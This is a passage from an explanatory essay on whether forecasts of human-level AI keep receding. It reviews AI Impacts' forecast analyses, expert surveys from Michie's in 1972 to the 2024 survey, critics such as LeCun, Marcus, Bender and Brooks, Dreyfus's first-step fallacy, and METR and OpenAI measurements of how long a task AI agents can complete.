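AI Impacts also recorded the earliest year by which each forecaster implied that AI was more likely than not, instead of taking midpoints. Taking midpoints can date a forecast of AI "within about 100 years" fifty years earlier than a forecast of AI "in about 100 years", though the first forecaster probably doesn't mean a date that much earlier. The change moved the median date from 2030 to 2037.

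On this measure, the correlation between the year of a forecast and its distance was 0.13. If the saying were true, the correlation would be about zero, because the distance wouldn't depend on the year. If everybody had been counting down to the same date, it would be strongly negative. So 0.13 is close to what the saying implies, but the median distance was 30 years, not twenty. AI Impacts also warns that most of the forecasts date from the last decade or two of the collection, so the correlation is little evidence about the long run.

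The forecasts from before and after 2000 were similarly distributed. The shares of older and newer forecasters who expected AI within any given number of years differed by at most about 15%, and chance could easily produce a gap of that size. But all six forecasts from before 1980 put AI closer than the median of 30 years away. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would do so is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, so the first people to publish dates were probably more optimistic than those who came later.

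When forecasts keep putting human-level AI the same number of years away as decades pass, AI Impacts counts that as some evidence against them, but weaker evidence than it seems, because a reasonable person's expectations can follow the same pattern. Suppose someone thinks that AI depends on a discovery with a 3.4% chance of happening in any given year, whatever has happened before. The chance that it happens within twenty years is 1 − 0.966²⁰, or about 50%. If ten years pass without the discovery, the chance for the next twenty years is still about 50%, so the median date has moved ten years later without any error by the forecaster. This defence works for people who are waiting for an unpredictable insight, but not for people who claim to see steady progress towards the goal, because their estimates of the time remaining ought to shrink.

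### Who is in the collection?

Muehlhauser thinks the collection is too narrow to support strong conclusions about any pattern in it. He estimates that three groups supply about 70% of the 65 forecasts:

- Five forecasts come from the earliest AI scientists, before 1971.
- Another 18 come from a close-knit circle of futurists that formed in the 1990s, mostly around two mailing lists.
- The blogger Alexander Kruel gathered 23 in interviews in 2011 and 2012.

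Muehlhauser puts the remaining forecasts at 29, which is probably a slip for 19. The three named groups contain 46 forecasts. With 19 others the total is 65, and the named groups make up 71% of it, which matches his "about 70%". With 29 others the total is 75, and they make up only 61%.

The futurists talked to one another regularly, so their forecasts aren't 18 independent opinions. The people who compiled the collection also had ties to this circle. They worked for MIRI, which one of the futurists had co-founded and which created the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. Muehlhauser suspects that a search through other social networks, such as the machine learning community, might have produced a fairly different set of forecasts. In his own reading, he came across several forecasts that the collection lacks.

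The record of forecasts also has a large gap, with only three dating from between 1971 and 1992, two by Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it might match the brain. Muehlhauser found that few experts treated human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after about 1973. He thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about *expert systems*, programs that reproduce a specialist's decisions on a narrow task such as configuring computer orders. "Always" is therefore hard to defend, since for about two decades hardly anybody seems to have published a date.

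### What surveys found

Surveys also reach people who would never have volunteered a date. AI Impacts expected public statements to come disproportionately from people with exciting things to say or strong agendas, so it compared seven surveys with public forecasts by similar people. It concluded that the surveys gave dates around a decade later, but this figure is rough. Three of the surveys gave later dates, by 7, 11 and 23 years, one gave a date two years earlier, and three fell within the range of the public statements.

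In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. According to Muehlhauser, 27% said 20 years or less, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The most common answer put human-level AI after 2022, and the other two turned out to be too early.

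AI Impacts takes the median of Michie's survey to be fifty years, though this is imprecise because respondents apparently had no option between twenty and fifty. Fifty years is still much longer than any of the six public forecasts from before 1980. Michie's respondents may have been more hopeful ten years earlier, before the field's first disappointments, but we have no survey from then to check. By 1972, only about a quarter of them expected human-level machines within twenty years.

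Muehlhauser knows of no other survey on the question until 2005. According to AI Impacts, most surveys since then had medians twenty to forty years away. *Timeline of AI timelines*, an online list of forecasts, includes a 2011 survey of people at a conference on the impacts of AGI, with a median of 2050 (39 years away), and Müller and Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey, with a median of 2040 (about 27 years away).

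The best evidence on whether the predicted date for human-level AI keeps moving later comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, because its questions have barely changed. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led it four times. Grace and colleagues report the first three rounds. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, reports the fourth, which was sent out in December 2024 and had its results published in September 2026. Each date is when the pooled answers give a 50% chance of human-level AI.

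| Survey | HLMI | Distance in years | Full automation of labour | Distance in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 120 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

(Portfolio gives 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 survey, a year earlier than Grace and colleagues do.)

The 2024 respondents put HLMI 18 years away, in 2042. That is 19 years sooner than the earlier estimate of 2061, and nearly all of the change came after the 2022 survey. If the distance had stayed at 45 years, the 2024 respondents would have expected HLMI in 2069, and even an unchanged date of 2061 would have left it 37 years away.

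In 2016, researchers put human-level AI 45 years away. The distance in the latest survey is close to twenty years because the forecast date has moved earlier, so that survey alone could wrongly suggest that the joke was right.

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) provides similar evidence, citing a smaller survey from 2024 in which 63% of AI researchers expected AGI within twenty years. In Michie's survey, 27% had expected human-level machines that soon. The two groups and their questions differ, but the gap is large.

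In the column on full automation, the date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, almost five times as fast as the saying implies. It then moved 48 years earlier in a single year. Answers this unstable can't be tracking anything very precisely. Grace and colleagues also found that, of the 18 tasks in the 2016 survey, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys and only three had earlier ones. These tasks give critics a better example of receding dates among recent AI researchers than HLMI does.

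The format of the question also has a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and the other half for the probability of HLMI by a given year. In 2023 the forecast was 17 years with the first format and 34 with the second. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* gives 29 and 46 years for 2022, so the forecast fell by 12 years in both formats. The gap between formats makes it hard to say how far away researchers think HLMI is, but it doesn't explain why they moved the date closer.

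A change in who answered could in principle explain it. In 2023 Grace and colleagues invited authors from six publication venues, up from two in 2022, but authors from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the old ones. About 15% of those contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, in which Grace defends the method, notes that researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were less likely to respond and expected HLMI earlier. According to Portfolio, the survey team also thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to.

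The first of these biases makes the pooled date too late, and the second probably does too if company researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the possibility of a bias in the other direction, since expert surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about their field. Grace herself sees little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable and recommends treating them as rough estimates. That seems right. The surveys are decent evidence that researchers changed their minds after 2022, but much weaker evidence about when HLMI will come.

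### Forecasts in 2026

Dates on Metaculus, a forecasting platform where members of the public submit predictions, have moved even more. In 2020 the median date for the first "general AI system" was 2062, according to *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. Metaculus' list of questions from July 2026 gives October 2032, so the distance fell from 42 years to about six. Chambers' version of the saying, in which AGI is perpetually 5 to 10 years away, fits the current date but not the 2020 one.

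The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, got a much later date. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives a median of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an unusually good record at forecasting. Both dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, to which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the experts' median would be later, because it would include the 20% chance of no AGI this century. The forecasts also use a demanding definition, under which AGI has to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

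The experts on this panel disagree a good deal, even about narrower achievements. In 2025 the institute asked them whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous math problems, by 2040. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts gave this an 81% chance, while another quarter gave it 30%.

Some researchers now think human-level AI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. By that definition, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The poll was small, and its definition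 is much easier to meet than the Forecasting Research Institute's, so it is weak evidence of whether researchers as a whole have changed their views since 2024.

Several prominent forecasters also shortened their timelines in late 2026, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz, an AI blogger, sees a somewhat under 50% chance that a system able to fully automate AI research will appear in 2027. He agrees that timelines should be shorter but worries that some people are overreacting and now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the default.

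The futurist Ray Kurzweil has kept to one date for much longer. In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala quoted him as calling it one of his "key (and consistent) predictions" that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. That date was 17 years away then and is three years away now. Because Kurzweil has kept it fixed, his forecast is specific enough to be proven wrong. That doesn't make him right, and a person who never revises a forecast may not be learning anything.

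## Who uses the failed forecasts against AGI claims today?

The best-known people who cite failed AI forecasts today are the computer scientist Yann LeCun, Gary Marcus, Rodney Brooks, the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. They all think this history counts against AI companies' claims, an argument much older than the companies themselves, but they disagree about much else. LeCun is sure that machines will one day match people, while Bender denies that "AI" refers to any single thing that could arrive.

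### The argument's own history

Simon's predictions drew objections before any of them could fail. According to Garvey's *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018), the mathematician Richard Bellman called them "magnificent" but "not scientific writing" in 1958. Simon and Newell answered that they had a duty to alert people to developments that were "only a decade off". Garvey thinks the alert worked, because the Pentagon's new research agency, ARPA (later DARPA), was soon funding AI at unprecedented levels.

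In 1983 Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, reviewed Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's *The Fifth Generation* for The New York Review of Books. The book urged the United States to respond to a Japanese government project to build machines that could reason and understand speech. Weizenbaum asked what computer enthusiasts had boasted of before and gave one example, Simon and Newell's claim that machines would handle the whole range of human problems in the "visible future". He called that ambition "as absurd today as it was twenty-five years ago".

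The chess prediction from the same talk would have been a better example for Weizenbaum, because it had a date and missed it, while this claim had no date. Besides citing the record, he also doubted Japan's project because he thought the machines would fall far short of "judgment" and "understanding" in the usual meanings of those words. He expected remarkable Japanese hardware within ten years, but nothing radically ahead of American designs. Garvey writes that American computer scientists later called the project a failure, but adds that it was basic research and never the bid for economic domination that Feigenbaum and McCorduck described.

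AI researchers were also worrying about their own promises. McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), in *The Dark Ages of AI*, printed the transcript of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it with a worst case. Within five years a large Pentagon programme would collapse "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll", Japan would give up, the start-ups would fail, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Some people, he said, already called this the "AI Winter". (The Wikipedia article *AI winter* has Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky giving the warning at that meeting. Schank was on the panel, but Minsky isn't among the panelists McDermott introduced.)

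Schank, also of Yale, described a failed forecast of his own. Ten years earlier a colleague, Eugene Charniak, had told him that he was promising too much, and Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "I haven't done them," he told the audience, and he now doubted whether fifty years would be enough. He thought too many people had left the hard problems to build products, and he wanted some of them to go back to science; he didn't conclude that the goal was wrong. In 2011 Minsky also blamed a change of direction, in a discussion reported in MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines*. He said there had been a lot of progress in the 1960s and 1970s, and "then something went wrong". Students, he said, now built robots that danced or played soccer but weren't making the robots smarter.

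John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon doubted that disappointment would lead to an AI winter. A system might do less than customers hoped, need better-trained people to build it, never get finished, or make mistakes, but he argued that in each case the customers would become better informed and keep paying. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected government funding to continue too, and even Drew McDermott thought both his worst case and a milder version of it were unlikely.

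They were too hopeful. The second AI winter began around the end of the decade, and in 1989, five years after the panel, the Pentagon dropped its project to build a self-driving battlefield truck. Muehlhauser found that many experts had learned caution from the first round of failures, but Schank, who made his ten-year promise in about 1974, had not.

Journalists and sceptics have used the failed forecasts. John Horgan's *Will Artificial Intelligence Ever Live Up to Its Hype?* offers one as a reason to doubt newer claims. In a 1984 article that Horgan edited, the computer scientist Frederick Hayes-Roth predicted that AI would soon replace experts in law, medicine and finance. When Horgan asked him years later how the prediction had held up, Hayes-Roth laughed and said, "You've got a mean streak." Kassan's *A.I. Gone Awry*, whose subtitle calls the search for AI "futile", begins with the news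 coverage of a company founded in 2005 to reach human-level AI through neuroscience.

*The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (American Heritage, 2001) makes the argument in its familiar modern form, opening with Minsky's 1967 statement and Simon's "any work that a man can do." A copy on the magazine's servers gives the original issue as February/March 2001, although the public website dates the column March 2025, which would make it a comment on the age of chatbots. The text fits the earlier date, since its example of successful AI is the cartoon assistant in Microsoft Word.

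The column calls teaching a computer to hold a true conversation an "ever-receding dream". Its writer had judged a contest between chatbots and human volunteers, and could always tell them apart after a couple of questions. But fifty years of failure at conversation turned out to be a poor guide to the next twenty-five. By 2026 even LeCun, who thinks poorly of chatbots, was complaining that they use language well enough to "fool us into thinking they are smart", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026).

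### LeCun and the wrong method

LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. He announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and he now chairs a start-up, AMI Labs. In his lecture at Brown he said that human-level AI is almost certainly harder than researchers think, because for 70 years "it's always been much harder than we thought". He also called the industry's bet that large language models (LLMs) will reach that level "complete BS".

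In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says there is "no question in my mind" that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He holds that AGI isn't near and won't come from the present method, but he doesn't support critics who think it may never come.

The failed forecasts can support only the first of these claims, because they are a reason to expect delay whatever method is used. To reject LLMs in particular, LeCun has to explain what is wrong with them.

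LeCun's diagnosis starts with the fact that LLMs learn by predicting the next word or part of a word. That works for text because the vocabulary is finite, so a model can give each possible next word a probability. Nobody knows how to do the same for the next frame of a video, where the possibilities are endless. LeCun wants systems to learn a *world model* instead. Such a model takes the state of the world at time *t* and an action, and predicts the state at time *t* + 1, leaving out details nobody could predict. A system with a world model could try out actions internally and choose the ones that lead to its goal. He argues that a pure LLM can't plan like this, so engineers have to train it for every situation it may meet, and it produces nonsense in the ones they missed.

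He also thinks LLMs learn very inefficiently. In a debate in December 2025, reported by The Decoder, he said an LLM might train on 30 trillion words, which would take a person half a million years to read. A four-year-old has taken in a similar amount of data through the eyes, about 10¹⁴ bytes, and has a grasp of physical objects that LLMs lack. (The Decoder puts the flow through the optic nerve at 20 megabytes per second. At that rate a child would reach 10¹⁴ bytes in under two months, so the figure should probably be two megabytes, which fits four years of about nine and a half hours a day.)

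LeCun's opponent in that debate was Adam Brown, a physicist who leads a research group working on Google DeepMind's Gemini models (Pioneer Works, *Do LLMs Understand?*, video, 2025). Brown replied that current models can solve Math Olympiad problems that weren't in their training data, and that researchers who look inside the models find computational pathways for mathematics that nobody programmed. He saw no sign that improvement was levelling off.

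The Olympiad result is good evidence against the claim that LLMs fail wherever their trainers haven't prepared them. It doesn't address LeCun's point about the physical world, where he said no robot could yet clear a dinner table. That limitation matters less if the definition covers only intellectual work than if it covers every task, as Grace and colleagues' definition of HLMI does.

The history is also less one-sided than LeCun's "always" implies. His account fits Simon's chess prediction, and in 2006 McCarthy used nearly the same words about Dartmouth. But Shannon had expected a long wait, and LeCun himself has overestimated how hard a problem would be. He told Manyika he was surprised that "a simple form of temporal prediction works so well for text", although he now calls that technology a dead end. He had worked on prediction from video for at least ten years, believing that success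 there would unlock everything else, but it turned out to be harder than he hoped and much harder than text.

If human-level AI has always been harder than its researchers thought, it is probably also harder than LeCun thinks. AMI Labs has raised over $1 billion to build world models, and his argument from history applies to that effort as much as to OpenAI's. He partly allows for this. He told the audience at Brown that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they are on a good path to human-level AI, but would not have built it yet.

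### Marcus and the promise of more data

Marcus relies on a shorter and more specific record than LeCun does. In his Royal Society talk, he complained of 25 years of promises about "a little bit more data". He said that neural networks often have trouble outside the kinds of things they have been trained on, and that he had written about this in 1998. R&D World quotes him as saying that society has made "literally a trillion dollar bet" on AGI being close.

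The bet depends on *scaling*, the principle that more data and computing power reliably produce better models. Marcus points out that this is an observed trend, not a law of nature. He compares it to Moore's Law, the growth in the number of components on a chip, which in his view has run out. He thinks scaling is fading too, citing two 2025 models, Meta's Llama 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, which he found "just okay".

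B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State made a similar complaint on the 1984 panel. He said people saw a few expert systems working and assumed that "all it takes is more of the same", such as expanding to 30,000 rules. The parallel helps Marcus because it is an earlier case of people hoping that size would make up for a missing idea. But people had to write an expert system's rules by hand, while an LLM learns from whatever text its makers can collect. And if scaling is an empirical trend, as Marcus says, then finding out whether it has stopped requires measurement. Two disappointing releases are thin evidence that it has, and they can't be used to judge the models that came later.

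R&D World contrasts Marcus with Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who says he is "70 to 80% there" on AGI. According to Brockman, new releases took AI from doing about 20% of a person's tasks to about 80%, and a model solved in 12 hours a problem that a physicist had been working on for some time. Brockman has an interest in people believing these claims, and the physicist story is hard to check because he doesn't name the physicist.

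Still, Brockman and Marcus agree on more than the contrast implies. Brockman accepts that the models are "very jagged", superhuman at some tasks and bad at some very basic ones, which is close to what Marcus has been describing. But he expects them to get better at the tasks they now do badly. Within a couple of years, he says, AI will be able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. By the end of 2028 it should be possible to say whether he or Marcus was right about this forecast.

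Richard Sutton, a pioneer of *reinforcement learning* (training by trial and reward), publicly praised Marcus's criticism of LLMs. His support was unexpected because his essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which admirers of scaling often quote, had argued that methods built on raw computing power always outperform others in the end. His change of mind doesn't add new evidence about what LLMs can do.

"Maybe we don't need AGI right now," Marcus also said, and he recommended specialised systems such as AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's program for predicting the structure of proteins. The 25 years of broken promises can't support that conclusion. He bases it on a theory of the mind. He thinks the mind has many parts that work in different ways, so a single method that learns to predict sequences will capture only one of them.

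### Bender and Hanna on AI as marketing

Bender and Hanna make little use of failed forecasts. Bender argues instead that "artificial intelligence" was a marketing term from the start and has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label that would tie together the diverse problems they wanted to work on, appeal to a funder, and distance them from Norbert Wiener's rival field of cybernetics. Programs that predict protein structures, play chess or translate languages are separate systems built for different purposes, and in her view calling them all AI creates the illusion of one thing that can learn anything.

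She accepts some modest kinds of generality. A system generalises if it works on data that its developers held back during training, and a type of algorithm is general-purpose if people can train it on many kinds of data. She objects to the further ambition of creating an algorithm that learns as flexibly as people do. She thinks this ambition has led researchers to claim general abilities, such as "visual understanding", based on a large dataset or a varied set of tests.

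Hanna and Bender think companies use the term "AGI" to inspire awe, as they once used "AI" before overuse in marketing weakened its effect. They compare this with a 1956 report in which Minsky described human beings as "instances of certain kinds of very complicated machines". They also cite a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as a system that could generate $100 billion in profit.

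They conclude that claims of AGI are "a cover for abandoning the current social contract". Promises of AGI helped to motivate both Stargate, a huge American investment in AI infrastructure, and a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House of Representatives passed in 2025. They advise anyone who hears such a promise to ask which social or political problems the speaker wants to paper over.

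That advice may well be sound, but the history of the name doesn't show that AGI is a myth. A label can help win a grant and still describe a real aim. The Dartmouth organisers also justified grouping their topics together by conjecturing that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Bender says that calling this a conjecture let them avoid supporting it. A more charitable reading is that they were telling the funder plainly that nobody had shown it to be true.

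One reply to the charge of marketing is that the promises are sincere. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Congress in 2024 that people in policy often treat AGI as a pipe dream or "a marketing ploy", while engineers at the big companies pursue it as "an entirely serious goal" (quoted in Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). If she is right, many of the people making the promises believe them. But Simon also believed his predictions, and so did the researchers who spent the money that followed.

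The better reply to Bender is that if one system can do many unrelated jobs, there is something to make forecasts about, whatever anyone thinks of the people selling it. Brockman says that OpenAI's work on speech, images and text is "all kind of one model", with small adjustments for each use. This is partly a plan, as OpenAI pulled back from its video generator, Sora, in part because it was built on different technology. Even so, Bender's picture of separate systems fits AlphaFold much better than it fits a chatbot that both writes software and works on physics.

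### Brooks and the end of steam

Wladawsky-Berger (2024) quotes Brooks as saying that AI has been "overestimated again and again", in the 1960s and in the 1980s, and that he published his own predictions, with dates, to counter what he saw as "irrational exuberance". Brooks made a similar but more balanced point in a 1988 magazine column, which Brooks (2025) reposted in *AI*. He wrote that the field had repeatedly inspired great expectations and had sometimes delivered.

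Brooks's newest version of the argument, *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (2026), is about technology in general. It begins with the rule that "things work until they don't" and uses steam as its example. Steam engines first pumped water out of coal mines in 1712. Later improvements let them drive factories, then boats and trains, then ships across an ocean, and from 1884 turbines that generate electricity. New uses stopped appearing around 1900, because steam lost the competition to power cars and was unsuitable for aircraft.

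Brooks writes that neural networks and reinforcement learning have had "tremendous success after success", but that their progress may stall too. He says we "do not know" when that will happen or how far they can go first. He thinks researchers should already be working on successors, because new technologies take decades to become practical. Steam pumps, for example, had been running for 57 years before the invention that made the engines much more efficient.

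This is the most cautious argument of the group and it's hard to disagree with, but it gives very little support to the claim that AGI is far off. Steam transformed the world several times over nearly two centuries before it reached its limit. Neural networks will reach a limit too, as every technology does, but that could happen before or after AGI.

Ray Kurzweil draws the opposite conclusion from the same observation. As Fisher and Severini explain his view, each technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but a new and steeper curve takes over each time, so overall progress stays exponential. The end of steam would not count against this view, since petrol and electricity followed. But his argument requires a successor to be ready when the old technology stalls, and the decades of preparation Brooks describes are a good reason to doubt that one always will be.

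Neither side in this older dispute over growth curves has a good forecasting record. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams, working from the growth in coal extraction, predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. Theodore Modis, Kurzweil's main critic, thinks growth under competition always levels off. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at about 72%. Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92% and still rising. Anyone who discounts Kurzweil because Adams was wrong should therefore discount Modis too.

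### Is the dispute really about history?

Fisher and Severini think that most arguments over the future of AI are of this kind. They divide the participants into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such hopes. Each camp has a strong and a weak wing. Strong transformationalists such as Kurzweil treat the change as inevitable, while weak ones such as Bostrom call it likely. Weak skeptics such as Modis make long-range forecasts of their own, while strong skeptics think nobody can make useful ones.

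According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the debate has to take a position on three questions that science can't settle: whether intelligence without biology is possible and recognisable, how far ahead it makes sense to predict, and whether innovation will speed up or slow down. On the last question, they say that progress accelerates if new ideas grow faster than the bottlenecks that hold innovation back, and stagnates if the bottlenecks grow faster. They cite an estimate that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years, so research effort would have to double in that time to keep progress at the same pace.

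They conclude that transformationalists carry the heavier burden of proof, because anyone who thinks AGI is near must argue that technology will keep growing exponentially. That asks too much, since a person who thinks present systems are already close to AGI needs to expect only a few more years of ordinary progress.

Their diagnosis fits Brooks and Kurzweil well, since they agree on what happened to past technologies but disagree about what it implies. It fits LeCun and Brown much less well. They disagree about whether LLMs can handle problems unlike those in their training data, which researchers can test by giving the models such problems.

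## Why did the early forecasts fail, and do the same causes operate now?

The second form of the failed-forecast argument is that today's forecasts will fail because the cause of the old failures still operates. A critic who uses it has to show that the cause misled forecasters in the 1960s and that it affects forecasts made in 2026. Until recently nobody had much evidence about the present, because nobody had measured how AI systems perform on real work.

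### From simple problems to real ones

In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition, he found an early success on an easy version of the problem, followed by much slower progress than researchers had promised. Muehlhauser considers Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the early years and guesses that he would have found it persuasive at the time.

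Hubert Dreyfus objected that researchers treated early success as the first part of a continuous path to the full solution. He called this the *first-step fallacy*, a name he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. His brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon. The monkey gets closer to the Moon, but it can't reach it by climbing taller trees.

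Dreyfus thought progress would stall because people and programs solved problems differently. People usually see at once what matters in a situation and ignore the rest. The programs of the time had to search through possibilities, guided by rules of thumb, and that works only when there aren't many. If a program must choose among ten actions at every step, looking *n* steps ahead means examining 10ⁿ outcomes. At 1,000 outcomes per second, looking three steps ahead takes one second, and looking ten steps ahead takes about 116 days.

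| Steps ahead | Outcomes with 10 choices per step | Time needed | Outcomes with 2 choices per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 | 1 second | 8 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 17 minutes | 64 |
| 12 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 32 years | 4,096 |

This growth is called a *combinatorial explosion*. A demonstration with three steps would make the problem look almost solved, but twelve steps would be hopeless, and a computer ten times as fast could search only one step further. Good rules of thumb that cut ten choices to two would let the program search twelve steps ahead in about four seconds. But the rules must never throw out the right choice, and for most real problems nobody knew how to write such rules.

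In his 1973 report, the mathematician James Lighthill named combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. The British government then ended support for AI research at all but two universities. Muehlhauser quotes the computer scientist Danny Hillis, who found MIT's AI lab in "explosive growth" when he visited as a freshman in 1974. When he joined a few years later, "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that", because the methods didn't seem to work on larger problems.

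If the same thing were happening now, AI systems would do well on short tasks and stop improving on longer ones. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures this with a *time horizon*: the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists METR's estimates for software tasks:

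- 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT
- 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023)
- 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024)
- 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025)
- 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026)

The horizon grew more than a thousandfold in a little over three years. Unlike the programs Hillis remembered, these models so far haven't got stuck as the problems became larger. That is good evidence against the simplest version of Dreyfus's diagnosis, at least for software.

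The measurements have serious limits, though. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks and left METR little evidence for an upper bound. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also quotes METR's list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every METR task, none involves dealing with other agents, few require care with a scarce resource, and very few punish a single mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of office workers. That goes too far, since a program that can't complete a long task under easy conditions won't complete it under hard ones. But success under easy conditions doesn't imply success under hard ones, and a forecaster who assumes it does is making the mistake Dreyfus identified.

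### What happens on real work?

The best public evidence on real work comes from OpenAI, which has begun to measure how often AI agents complete the tasks its researchers give them. (An *agent* is a model that can act on its own over many steps, for example by writing and running code.) OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reports these estimated success rates without human help:

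| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, but their success rate rose a lot for both task lengths in seven months. Better agents may not explain the whole rise. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). This could push the success rate up if researchers learn what agents are good at, or down if they hand over harder work as the agents improve.

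The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data like these contradict the forecasts built on METR's chart. He estimates that agents complete 80% of tasks that are about nine minutes long at Google and about 16 minutes long at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure above the reported one to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 times longer for Google and 33 times longer for OpenAI.

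A higher success rate matters because real projects consist of many tasks. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each task has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of completing a project of ten tasks in a row, unless somebody catches its mistakes along the way.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks that AI can do doubles every four months, as METR's benchmark horizon has recently, real work would trail the benchmark by about 20 months. A fixed gap would therefore delay a forecast by a year or two, not by decades. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap isn't fixed. He finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will be much longer than 20 months, but a few months at one company can't establish a trend.

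Some work has no correct answer that an agent can check itself against. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that OpenAI's agents have cut the time researchers need to test experimental tools from several days to one. But the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and often need close supervision. Dreyfus would have expected this, since he thought programs were bad at seeing what matters in a situation.

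### Chess and the core of intelligence

The early researchers who thought chess was the core of human intellect were generalising from people. A person who plays chess well can usually also read a newspaper and plan a holiday, so a machine that played well seemed likely to be close to doing those things too.

Brooks (2017) lists confusing performance with competence among seven mistakes that lead to bad AI predictions. People are good at judging from someone's performance on one task what else that person can do, but the same skill misleads them about machines. Deep Blue, for example, beat the world chess champion but could do little besides play chess.

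As an example of how limited programs were, Brooks wrote in 2017 that none could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student after a month of a first programming class. Judged by performance, this is no longer true, since OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Brooks could reply that performance isn't understanding, but he would then need another way to test for understanding.

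Mathematics and programming are the tasks most likely to mislead forecasters now, as chess once did. Companies train models on them with reinforcement learning, which works best when a computer can check the answer automatically. It is harder to use when success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. If skill at checkable tasks doesn't carry over to other tasks, forecasts based on it will repeat the early forecasters' mistake.

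Some evidence suggests that AI's success on tasks with checkable answers carries over poorly to open-ended work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests, which include longer and more open-ended tasks than the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, describes two tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. eWeek's *OpenAI Unleashes FrontierScience for AI-Fueled Scientific Reasoning* reports a similar gap in an earlier model, GPT-5.2 from late 2025, which scored 77% on science olympiad questions but 25% on open-ended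 research tasks.

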